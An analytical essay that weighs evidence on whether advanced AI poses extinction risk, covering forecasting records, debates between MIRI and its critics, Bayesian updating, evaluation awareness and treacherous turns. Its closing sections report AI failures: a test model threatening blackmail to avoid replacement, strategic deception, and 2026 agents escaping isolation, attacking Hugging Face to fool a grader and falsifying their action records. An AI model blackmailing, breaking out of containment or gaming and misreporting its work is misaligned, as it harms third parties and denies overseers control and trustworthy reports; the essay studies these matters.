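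The result is also better evidence of how fast AI progresses than of whether that progress is gradual or sudden. AI got better at competition mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but it did so through a series of improving models rather than in one leap.

### *AGI Ruin* after four years

In spring 2026, a LessWrong user went through Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* point by point and judged how well it had held up. The reviewer isn't an alignment researcher but consulted people who know the field better, and initially expected to disagree with Yudkowsky's critics as much as with Yudkowsky.

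The reviewer still agrees with most of the list, including the claim that an arbitrarily powerful AI system would kill everyone if its developers failed to align it. The reviewer also accepts that an AI system able to take over the world has options that a weaker one lacks, so it might behave differently. The reviewer still agrees with Yudkowsky's warning that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts may partly remove the thoughts, but may also partly teach the model to hide them.

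Several other points fared worse:

- Yudkowsky argued that skills spread so readily that nobody could build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. The reviewer says this "just turned out to be wrong", at least in the way that matters, because companies spend billions of dollars on separate training for separate skills.
- He argued that humanity can't simply decide not to build advanced AI. The reviewer thinks governments could stop it for well over two years if they were serious, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares now call for exactly this.
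- He argued that AI powerful enough to rescue humanity would have to act on knowledge that people lack, so they couldn't check its plans. The reviewer answers that current models are far better than the reviewer at finding security flaws, yet do almost nothing that the reviewer couldn't follow if they explained it.
- He expected many alignment problems to appear after a sharp gain in capability. No such gain had arrived by the time of the review, although AI companies were already relying heavily on AI for their own research.

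The reviewer ended up with a much lower opinion of Yudkowsky and a much higher one of Christiano, partly because of Christiano's account of how companies would train and use AI. Another reason was that Yudkowsky was regularly the only person in these discussions who made no testable predictions. The reviewer felt that Yudkowsky often wrote about dangers in a way that sounded concrete but didn't contradict what his opponents expected, in large part because he used vague thresholds such as "sufficiently powerful".

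Other LessWrong users objected to nearly all of this. The reviewer had originally written that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted the rocket's path quite precisely. One commenter replied that it was basically just Christiano, that the gap between the two men wasn't huge, and that Christiano had lost the olympiad bet. A second commenter pointed out that he himself had publicly agreed with Christiano's predictions in 2022. The first commenter conceded that there was more than one such person but still thought nobody had been precise. The reviewer softened the original sentence.

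The longest argument was about the red and blue cars. A commenter said that training for software engineering also makes models better at law, and that companies can push one skill only a little way ahead of the rest. The commenter added that a cautious person wouldn't want AI to be good at software engineering, because that speeds up AI research. The reviewer replied that if skills spread so easily, companies would train their models on cheap mathematics problems, and the models would get better at law without being trained on it. A third person had thought there was some chance that the training behind OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would carry over to many other skills. When it carried over only a little, he concluded that advanced AI was somewhat further away than he had thought.

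It seems clear that skills spread to some extent, so the absolute form of the claim fails. But Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that nobody can make AI good enough at alignment research to be useful without also making it good at dangerous things. AI companies could probably help to settle this, because they must know how much of the gain from software training shows up in other subjects, but they don't publish it.

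The example of security flaws also proves less than the reviewer suggests, because someone who can program can follow an explanation of a programming error. A commenter offers the harder case of a machine design so new that people would need months or years to understand it, and might not have that long. Another commenter thinks the reviewer misread Yudkowsky's point about refraining from building AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allowed that powerful countries could delay it, but said that this only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. The reviewer also offered to remove the section on whether AI can learn to care about the world and not just its own inputs, after a commenter showed that it attacked a position Yudkowsky didn't hold.

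These objections don't refute the criticism about testable predictions. Yudkowsky did publish his list in advance, and many people denied it, but four years of progress couldn't show who was right about most of the items. This helps explain why the reviewer could agree with most of the list and still be unimpressed.

### The book after one year

On 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares published *One Year Closer* with Duncan Sabien to assess the book against the year's events. The title leaves little doubt that they think events are heading where the book said they would.

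Yudkowsky and Soares first note that AI agents learned to automate software tasks that take hours, and that Anthropic found its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. They then describe the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents got loose on the internet and broke into other companies' systems. They focus mostly on how the agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources.

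The book gave no date for superintelligence and no list of things to expect by September 2026, so neither rapid nor slow progress over the year could have counted much against it. Its claim that training doesn't reliably produce the preferences developers intend is easier to test. Yudkowsky and Soares made that claim in advance, Barnett and colleagues denied it, and OpenAI was not trying to produce agents that cheat and break into companies. On this claim, the year's events support the book more than its critics. They did not test the claim that everyone will die.

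### People who expected less

Many people have dismissed the danger of superintelligence because they didn't think AI would get anywhere near it, but such predictions have a poor record. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The least accurate forecasts came from the general public and from superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but the majority were still too low.

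| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
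| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Two months later it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called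 "pure fantasy".

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the benchmarks. When scores rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can pass a test within a couple of years of it looking almost impossible.

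The pessimists about AI progress were right about some things. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Some enthusiasts have also done badly. Of the five high-profile predictions listed by AI Forecast Ledger that have come due, only one was correct, the gold medal at the olympiad. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has since put the existential threat from AI at more than 50%, expected it to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. We can't judge how accurate enthusiasts are in general from five predictions chosen for being high-profile. But they show that someone can be far too early about one job and still be right that most people underestimate AI. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders promise within six months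 will arrive in six to eighteen months. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that *AI 2027* also expected progress too soon, but it still came closer than most.

These errors remove one popular reason for dismissing the risk of extinction, the belief that AI wouldn't be able to do original mathematics for thirty years. The errors matter much less to critics such as Barnett, who never relied on slow progress.

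### From capabilities to alignment

Nearly all of these forecasts are about what AI can do and when. The ruin argument also depends on claims about what AI will want and whether people can control it, and someone who forecasts capabilities well might be bad at predicting those things. Todd's company leaders predicted their own products fairly well, but they have an obvious interest in believing the products are safe.

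Suppose a reader can't evaluate the arguments and simply averages two forecasters, one who gives catastrophe a 90% chance and one who gives it 20%. With equal trust in both, the reader's estimate is 55%. Now suppose the second forecaster's record on capabilities turns out to be so much better that the reader trusts them four times as much:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

That is a large drop, but it leaves a chance of about one in three. The lower figure also assumes that skill at predicting capabilities carries over fully to alignment. If it carries over only partly, the estimate should be between 34% and 55%.

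Christiano's success at prediction is not a reason to think that AI is safe, because he is also a pessimist, though a less confident one than Yudkowsky. He agrees that powerful AI has "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", and that such a takeover could come as a sudden coup. He also agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, though he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments beforehand. He expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, and that nothing will therefore force them to solve it in time.

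Some predictions about capabilities bear directly on alignment because they concern the conditions under which people will have to solve it. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from each model before they build the next, and if AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, it can help them with alignment. Christiano predicted both and has been mostly right so far, which is the best reason in his record for putting the risk below Yudkowsky's estimate. But these are also the predictions most likely to fail if AI research speeds up as much as he now fears.

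Forecasts about alignment research would be a better test, but few people have made any with dates. Yudkowsky made one in September 2022, when he set up a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether researchers would, by the end of 2026, find a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science researchers in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25%. A LessWrong user points out that even this forecast is ambiguous. Yudkowsky may have doubted that researchers would make much progress, or he may have thought that the patterns were too simple to surprise anyone. Only the first reading would make it a prediction about how hard alignment is.

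The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows why success in mathematics may not carry over to alignment research. Christiano argues that people will be able to use alignment research done by AI because, in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Mathematics is the best case for this argument. No human could have read the proof's 17.4 million lines of Lean, but a computer could check them all, so nobody had to trust Claude. Nobody has a program that can check whether a plan for aligning superintelligence will work. People would have to judge the plan by reading it and testing it on weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how reliable either method would be.

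## Does the good behaviour of current AI models count against the arguments?

People already test safety methods on weaker systems, and most of the time the systems behave well. Language models such as GPT-4 usually work out what a user means and do it, even when the literal words would allow something absurd. They give sensible answers to most ethical questions. In ordinary use, they also normally accept correction, such as when a user interrupts them or tells them to undo an hour's work. Barnett and colleagues cite the progress in control from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They add that millions of people use these models every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, often after giving them new tools.

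Critics think the good behaviour of current models shows that alignment is easier than MIRI believes. MIRI replies that we can learn little about strong systems from the good behaviour of weak ones.

### How much depends on one number

Suppose a reader gives the ruin argument's conclusion a probability of 20%, and thinks good behaviour by today's models is 99% likely if the conclusion is false. The reader still has to decide how likely it is if the conclusion is true. If the answer is 90%, the odds rule gives:

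1/4 × 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.227

That is a probability of about 18.5%, so the reader has hardly moved. If the answer is 30%, the result is very different:

1/4 × 0.30/0.99 ≈ 0.076

The probability is now about 7%. A second reader who starts at 90% would end at 89% with the first answer and 73% with the second. The 99% figure affects the result much less. If we lower it to 95%, the first reader ends at 19.1% with the first answer and 7.3% with the second.

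Both sides can therefore agree about how current models behave and still disagree about what that shows, because they disagree about how today's AI would behave if its successors were going to kill everyone.

### What MIRI expected to be hard

One way to estimate that likelihood is to look at what MIRI expected before language models existed. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) says that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. He separates three tasks: getting an AI system to understand human values, specifying those values, and getting the system to care about them. To specify our values, we need something we can consult to find out how good or bad any outcome is. A system that understands our values might not meet this need, because it might lie about them or stay silent.

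According to Barnett, MIRI expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them. He thinks GPT-4 is well on the way to solving the first problem, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AI to be unable to understand them.

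Yudkowsky answered in a comment under Barnett's post that he had not at any point since 1996 expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping its goals. Barnett replied that he had never said otherwise, and much of the long argument that followed was about who had said what.

Both sides can find support in MIRI's old texts. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever you specify happen. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you tell the device to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a note he added in 2024, he says the story isn't about AI and shows only how much information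 it takes to describe human values. He says this bears on what we would have to make a superintelligence want, not on what it could predict. At least one LessWrong reader finds it implausible that the story isn't a parable about AI.

In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty, he said, was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Soares on learning values, similarly warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor".

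But the same paper says that builders must make a system pursue human intentions, not just make it intelligent enough to understand them. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda makes both points on the same page. It compares a machine that understands its makers to humans, who know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraception anyway. It also says that writing out human intentions for a machine is implausible even for simple tasks, and suggests having machines learn them from data, as they learn to recognize cats.

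MIRI therefore distinguished understanding from caring before it saw GPT-4. But Barnett is right that MIRI presented specifying what people want as a serious difficulty, and often illustrated it with machines that take instructions too literally, which language models rarely do. MIRI's Rob Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

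It is less clear that GPT-4's answers amount to a specification that a superintelligence could safely pursue. One of MIRI's defenders pointed out in the same comments that an equally short program could phone a random number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that would help with alignment. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI system itself.

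Soares objects that everyday ethics was never the hard part. GPT-4 can tell you to call for help if a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Soares says we need concepts that stay good when a superintelligence pursues them as far as it can. This is Goodhart's Law again, since the outcomes that GPT-4 would rate highest may include some that only look good. Another commenter thinks that by "human values" Barnett means what people say when asked, while MIRI means what people would conclude after ideal reflection.

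When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said that if the next models were trained only on data from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, he didn't expect them to come up with indirect answers, such as working out what humanity would want if it were wiser. He admitted that this only loosely tested the ability he cared about.

Soares also estimates that choosing a good goal is less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest is getting any chosen goal into the system. If he is right, even a complete solution to the specification problem would not refute MIRI's main argument. Barnett's evidence counts mostly against an older view, common on LessWrong around 2015, that AI would follow a slightly wrong instruction to a disastrous extreme.

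### Theories that cover present models

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues more broadly from a theory of training that he applies to both today's models and future ones, so he can keep checking it against new results. He thinks that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, that a model usually generalizes as a non-expert who had watched its training would expect, and that the reward signal doesn't have to be perfect. He says that if the ruin argument allows anything to happen before the disaster, that is a weakness, because the evidence will favour any theory that correctly predicts what does happen.

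One of Turner's examples is Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares possible training data with a written principle such as "be nice", and developers train on the data only if it passes. The model is in effect reasoning about its own future training, which Turner grants is a crude form of reflection. He says that people who thought this kind of reflection would need deep philosophical progress should have expected the method to work badly, but it worked well. He also reports that he predicted how well researchers could adjust a model's tendencies by adding to its internal activity, while the person he was arguing with expected the opposite. If his memory is accurate, this result counts in his favour, because he made the prediction in advance and it was disputed.

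One opponent replied, much as Kokotajlo did, that AI will look great "until it explodes" and that both sides earn equal credit until then. Another compared the ruin argument to a theory of good moves in Go, which nobody should judge by how well it predicts chess. This commenter accepted that correct predictions about current models therefore wouldn't support the ruin argument either. Yudkowsky and Soares can't use this defence, because they cite the misbehaviour of current models as support for their theory.

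The participants also discussed how long the methods then in use would keep working, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One participant argued that the capability level at which this method fails matters a great deal, because if it still works a little above human level, people could use well-behaved AI to align the next generation. Another expected it to fail for systems that are highly agentic, know a lot about their own situation and have internal workings that are hard to inspect. This person said such systems would be too intelligent to fail by taking requests literally. GPT-4 was not very agentic, so it hardly tested this prediction, but the agents of 2026 test it much better.

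### The colleague with the cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to discount good behaviour. If an AI model says it is friendly, they write, "that's just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it until it said that sort of thing. They argue that many different goals could lead a model to act friendly, and that most of them would turn out badly if a powerful system pursued them hard.

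Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say this about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone. Perhaps most possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous. But they argue that nobody should take the idea of a poisoning plot seriously without specific evidence that the colleague wants to kill people.

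A colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but the mere possibility of a hidden motive is no reason to believe in one. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people, and very few of them poison an office. We have no such experience of superintelligence, so the cookie example doesn't show that friendly behaviour by an AI is strong evidence of good motives. A reader who began with a high estimate of the risk has no reason to lower it much.

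The colleague also chose to bake, whereas developers select models for friendliness. A better comparison may be a shop assistant whose employer dismisses anyone who is rude. Most shop assistants are decent, but we don't know that from their politeness, because the job requires it.

The behaviour of models in unfamiliar situations is better evidence for the critics, because developers can't have trained a model on every such situation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models act strangely when people give them jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around their training. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to be surrounded by inputs chosen to make it fail. But its surroundings could differ greatly from its training even if nobody were trying to make it fail, because its own abilities would give it options that no earlier model had.

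Vojta Kovarik, who worked on the extinction version of Goodhart's Law, takes a middle position in the discussion of Barnett's post. He thinks current models do care about our preferences but doubts that a powerful AI system would care about them robustly, which would include still caring under much stronger optimization and not caring about other things as well. He says he would change his mind somewhat if developers could make models immune to jailbreaks without adding separate filters. Another commenter asks people who say that models merely predict our preferences how they know this. The question is fair because nobody can test the claim that a model doesn't "really" care until someone says what caring would look like.

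### "Nearly no data"

Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, rejects almost all evidence from current models. He says the argument that AI will cause human extinction is about systems that, like humans, can plot silently and then act on their plans. He agrees with critics that language models contain no hidden plotter, and concludes that they are therefore the wrong systems to study. He compares studying them to studying a gorilla's brain to learn how to win a debate about moral philosophy.

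He thought developers could make language models a thousand times larger without endangering the world, as long as they kept the same training setup. But he thought the limits that made the models safe would also prevent them from making great discoveries. He worried that researchers would find a small change that removed the limits and not notice that it removed the safety too.

Unlike many people in this dispute, Ruthenis said what would change his mind. He imagined a model that runs into an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software, builds up layers of new theory to solve it, and then finishes the program. This would change his mind only if it were common and the system resembled the language models of the time and was safe for the same reasons.

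His argument was stronger when GPT-4 was the best model. Systems descended from those language models have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so they seem to have passed at least the mathematical part of his test. If they are still safe for the reasons he gave, he was wrong that safety and limited ability go together. If newer training methods have removed the old limits, the models now belong to the class he was worried about, or are close to it, and their behaviour is the data he said was missing. He could answer that they still lack some important ability, but he would have to say which one.

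Even in 2023, some readers thought Ruthenis had overstated his case. One said the lack of catastrophic misalignment in ordinary chatbots isn't much evidence about more powerful systems, but researchers could learn a lot from careful experiments on current ones. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate, though he mostly stood by it. Another reader said AI could have needed to be as goal-directed as a chimpanzee to become as useful as a language model, but it didn't. People can control language models much better than animals. This discovery about how ability and goals are connected slightly weakens MIRI's premise that very capable systems will be goal-directed.

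### When good behaviour might stop

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to good behaviour only after seeing it. But *Context disaster*, a page on Arbital, a reference website that Yudkowsky helped to build, warned before modern language models existed that an AI system might behave well in development and badly once it is powerful. It says that people who expect alignment to be difficult would rate their surprise at this outcome at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

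One reason is that a more capable system has more options. Suppose developers train an AI system to make people smile. While it is weak, the only way it can do this is to be helpful. Later it could give people heroin or build countless tiny models of smiling faces. Let *U* be the AI system's own measure of success and *V* the value of the outcome to humans, with 0 for never running the system at all. If Π₁ is the small set of plans available to the weak system and Π₂ the larger set available to the strong one, the problem is that:

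*V*(the plan in Π₁ with the highest *U*) > 0

*V*(the plan in Π₂ with the highest *U*) < 0

The system has the same goal throughout and has never pretended to have another. Testing it while it is weak can't reveal the problem unless the tests include the options it will have only later.

The other main reason is deception, which Arbital calls a "treacherous turn". A system may realize that its developers would change its goal if they knew what it was, and behave as they wish until they can no longer stop it.

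Critics can also quote this page, because in its story about smiles the AI system first discovers that it can tickle people, and the programmers notice and correct the fault. So at least this version of the argument includes visible faults along the way, and if models never produced any, that would count against it.

A simpler problem already affects safety tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. The model doesn't need a long-term plot for this. It may just have learned that careful behaviour goes down well in situations that look like tests. Suppose a misaligned model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and behaves well 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes a fraction *a* of the tests, the probability that it behaves well in any one of them is:

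*a* + 0.30 × (1 − *a*)

If it recognizes none of the tests, the probability that it behaves well is 30%, and good behaviour lowers the first reader's estimate from 20% to 7%, as before. If it recognizes half of them, the probability is 65% and the estimate falls only to about 14%. If it recognizes nine in ten, the probability is 93% and the estimate falls to 19%.

Companies describe the abilities and safety of new models in reports called system cards. In spring 2026 a LessWrong user complained that Anthropic's system cards and its latest risk report gave less and less assurance that its models were aligned. According to this user, Anthropic's case relied substantially on the models lacking the abilities needed to hide misalignment, and the models were gaining those abilities. One such ability is recognizing tests, so good test results are weaker evidence of alignment when a model is better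 at recognizing them.

GPT-4 was probably not clever enough to keep up a pretence across millions of conversations, so we can take its behaviour more or less at face value, but it was very different from a superintelligence. Later models are more like one, but it is harder to know whether they are pretending.

Ordinary use avoids part of the problem because the conversations are real, but it rarely gives a model anything to gain by misbehaving. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that what matters is safe behaviour on the inputs that make rogue options available. A request for help with a spreadsheet makes no such option available. Tests can include one, but the model may recognize that it is being tested.

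The same difficulty applies to evidence that models accept correction. MIRI expects a system to resist correction if it has a goal that correction would threaten, understands this, and has some chance of succeeding. A model that rewrites a paragraph when asked meets none of these conditions, so its obedience barely tests MIRI's premise. It would be stronger evidence against the premise if a capable agent in the middle of a long project let its developers replace its goal when it could have stopped them and had no reason to suspect a test. Researchers might also be able to look for signs of deception inside the model, rather than rely on its behaviour, if their tools become reliable enough.

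### What each side can cite

To support a low number such as 30%, critics can cite MIRI's own stories of machines misfiring visibly and early, Turner's successful predictions, and the fact that models mostly stay helpful in situations their developers never planned for. To support a number such as 90%, MIRI can cite its early distinction between understanding and caring, the fact that training produces friendly behaviour whatever the motives behind it, and the fact that today's models have nothing to gain by rebelling. The Arbital page supports MIRI less directly than it seems to, because it says that good behaviour in a weak system may well be followed by bad behaviour in a strong one, but doesn't say how likely the weak system was to behave well in the first place.

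Part of the difficulty is that the "ruin argument" covers more than one theory. Suppose the first reader splits the 20% equally between two versions. In the literal version, AI takes instructions too literally and the fault shows early, so good behaviour by today's models is only 10% likely. In the hidden version, the wrong goals don't show until AI is powerful, so good behaviour is 95% likely. The average is:

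0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525

Good behaviour then lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 11.7%. The estimate would fall to 2.5% for a reader who had believed only in the literal version, but stay above 19% for one who had believed only in the hidden version. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Barnett can be right that many people should have become more optimistic even if Soares is right that he has little reason to.

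Good behaviour also becomes less informative as it continues, because after the first observation the hidden version accounts for about 90% of the reader's remaining probability of catastrophe. If the next generation of models behaves equally well under the same conditions, the estimate falls only from 11.7% to 10.4%. To lower it much further, critics need good behaviour that would be unlikely if the hidden version were true, from a system that could gain by behaving badly and doesn't know it is being watched.

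## Do failures of AI safety count in favour of the arguments?

In tests, AI models have blackmailed people and cheated on tasks, and in 2026 they broke into the systems of real companies. Yudkowsky and Soares cite failures like these as support for their theory, while Barnett and colleagues think the failures look like ordinary human faults. How much a failure can support either side depends partly on a rule of probability that applies to both.

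### The average of tomorrow's opinions

Someone's confidence in a claim today must equal the average of the confidence they might have tomorrow, with each possibility weighted by how likely they think it is. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives "the law of total expectation" as another name for this rule. For a hypothesis *H* and a possible observation *E*:

P(*H*) = P(*H* given *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* given not *E*) × P(not *E*)

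Suppose a reader puts the ruin argument's conclusion at 30% and thinks next year's models are as likely as not to misbehave seriously. If misbehaviour would raise the reader's confidence to 40%, its absence must lower it to 20%:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

A reader who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 30% might plan to raise it to 40% if an AI system misbehaves and leave it at 30% otherwise. If misbehaviour is as likely as not, that reader expects to end up at 35% on average. The reader should either move to 35% now or be willing to lower the estimate when nothing goes wrong.

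Seeing a failure can raise confidence in the arguments much less than seeing none would lower it. If the reader thinks misbehaviour is 90% likely, and seeing it would raise their confidence only from 30% to 32%, its absence must lower their confidence to 12%. So when people confidently predict failures, each failure adds little support for their arguments, and the absence of any would count heavily against them. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from the war in Ukraine of the opposite case, where the predicted event is unlikely. Under one theory, each new weapon that Western countries send has a 2% chance of provoking Vladimir Putin into using a tactical nuclear weapon. Under a rival theory, it has no chance of doing so. If the theories start with even odds, three new weapons without a nuclear strike lower the probability of the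 first theory only from 50% to 48.5%, whereas a strike would have proved it.

The rule forbids counting both outcomes as evidence for the same belief. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described how their accusers did this. They treated both a wicked life and a good one as proof of a woman's guilt, because they said witches try to seem virtuous. Someone who expects misaligned AI to hide its goals can give good behaviour almost no weight as evidence, but can't count both good and bad behaviour as signs of misalignment.

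Critics have to watch their numbers too. Consider again the reader at 20% who thought good behaviour 90% likely if the conclusion is true and 99% likely if it is false, and who therefore hardly moved when models behaved well. Those figures leave 10% and 1% for bad behaviour, which is a likelihood ratio of 10:

1/4 × 10 = 2.5

One serious failure would raise this reader's confidence in the arguments from 20% to 71%. Most critics would say that a 1% chance of such a failure is far too low, since they expect developers to make AI safe by finding faults and fixing them. That is reasonable, but these critics must then also lower the 99% chance of a clean record, which makes a clean record weaker evidence for their side.

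### Being alarmed later

People often become much more worried about AI when a new model impresses them. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), Carlsmith argues that this makes sense if the model surprised them but is usually a mistake if they saw it coming. He gives the example of someone who thinks a future model has an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and who would put catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their confidence today should be:

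0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But it is hard to be afraid of a model that doesn't exist yet, so this person might guess that they would be at only 20% after seeing it, which gives 18% today. Then the model arrives, just as they expected, and they jump to 50%. Carlsmith points out that somebody could exploit this by betting with them. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. They would agree now to sell it for $30 if the model proves scary smart, because they expect to think it is worth $20 by then. When the time comes to sell, they think it is worth $50.

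The rule also limits how much anyone can expect their worry to grow. If someone's confidence is *p* and they see a chance *q* of its later reaching *x* times that level, those futures alone contribute *q* × *x* × *p* to the average, which can't exceed *p*:

*q* ≤ 1/*x*

Someone at 1% can therefore give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad would have to be at least 99.99% sure that no evidence would ever raise his estimate to 0.2%. (Thorstad later called his figure too generous, and he doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all.)

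Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 5% estimate in 2021 included a 65% chance that developers would build the relevant systems by 2070, so it implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% once such systems existed. He realized he expected to be more frightened than that, and more than doubled the 5% estimate.

The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can assign at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%, and someone who is 90% sure can assign at most a 20% chance to ever dropping to 50%. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person say that they would accept evidence as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort, a policy the rule forbids.

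Worry that grows gradually is an exception. Carlsmith imagines a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. A mile downstream they will probably see no sign saying "No waterfall", and the risk will rise to 10%. They can predict this rise without being inconsistent, because there is a 20% chance that the sign will be there and the risk will fall to zero. Likewise, someone who isn't sure that superintelligence is possible can expect to worry more as it gets closer. But this can't justify a jump from 8% to 50%.

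Carlsmith says that if an old estimate was too low, it is best to admit it rather than cling to it for the sake of consistency. Suppose a critic in early 2026 put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and would have raised that to 10% if AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked a company. Those estimates were consistent only if the critic thought such an attack was at most 10% likely. If they thought it was 50% likely, their estimate of catastrophe should already have been at least 5%.

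### Blackmail in a test

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025, describes the best-known AI safety failure of that year. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when it read in the emails that the new system shared its values and was more capable, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

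The researchers had designed the test to leave Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. It nearly always described its actions openly, and Anthropic found no coherent hidden goals.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had earlier found that a preliminary version strategically deceived people more than any other leading model it had studied, and it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic thought the deception was largely due to the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions. In most of the tests, Apollo had told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost".

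MIRI's argument implies that a capable system will resist replacement when that helps it achieve its goal, and Claude did resist. Anyone who had thought this very unlikely should take MIRI's premise more seriously. But the researchers had told Claude to think about its goals and had removed every decent way to pursue them, so the 84% rate is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

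### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

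Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. One agent became an organizer and sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the group could learn from. The agents also studied how to alter the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

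The agents didn't need to do any of this. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they held back because they believed the marking program would check their method, which OpenAI hadn't set it up to do.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had too much material to read it all themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

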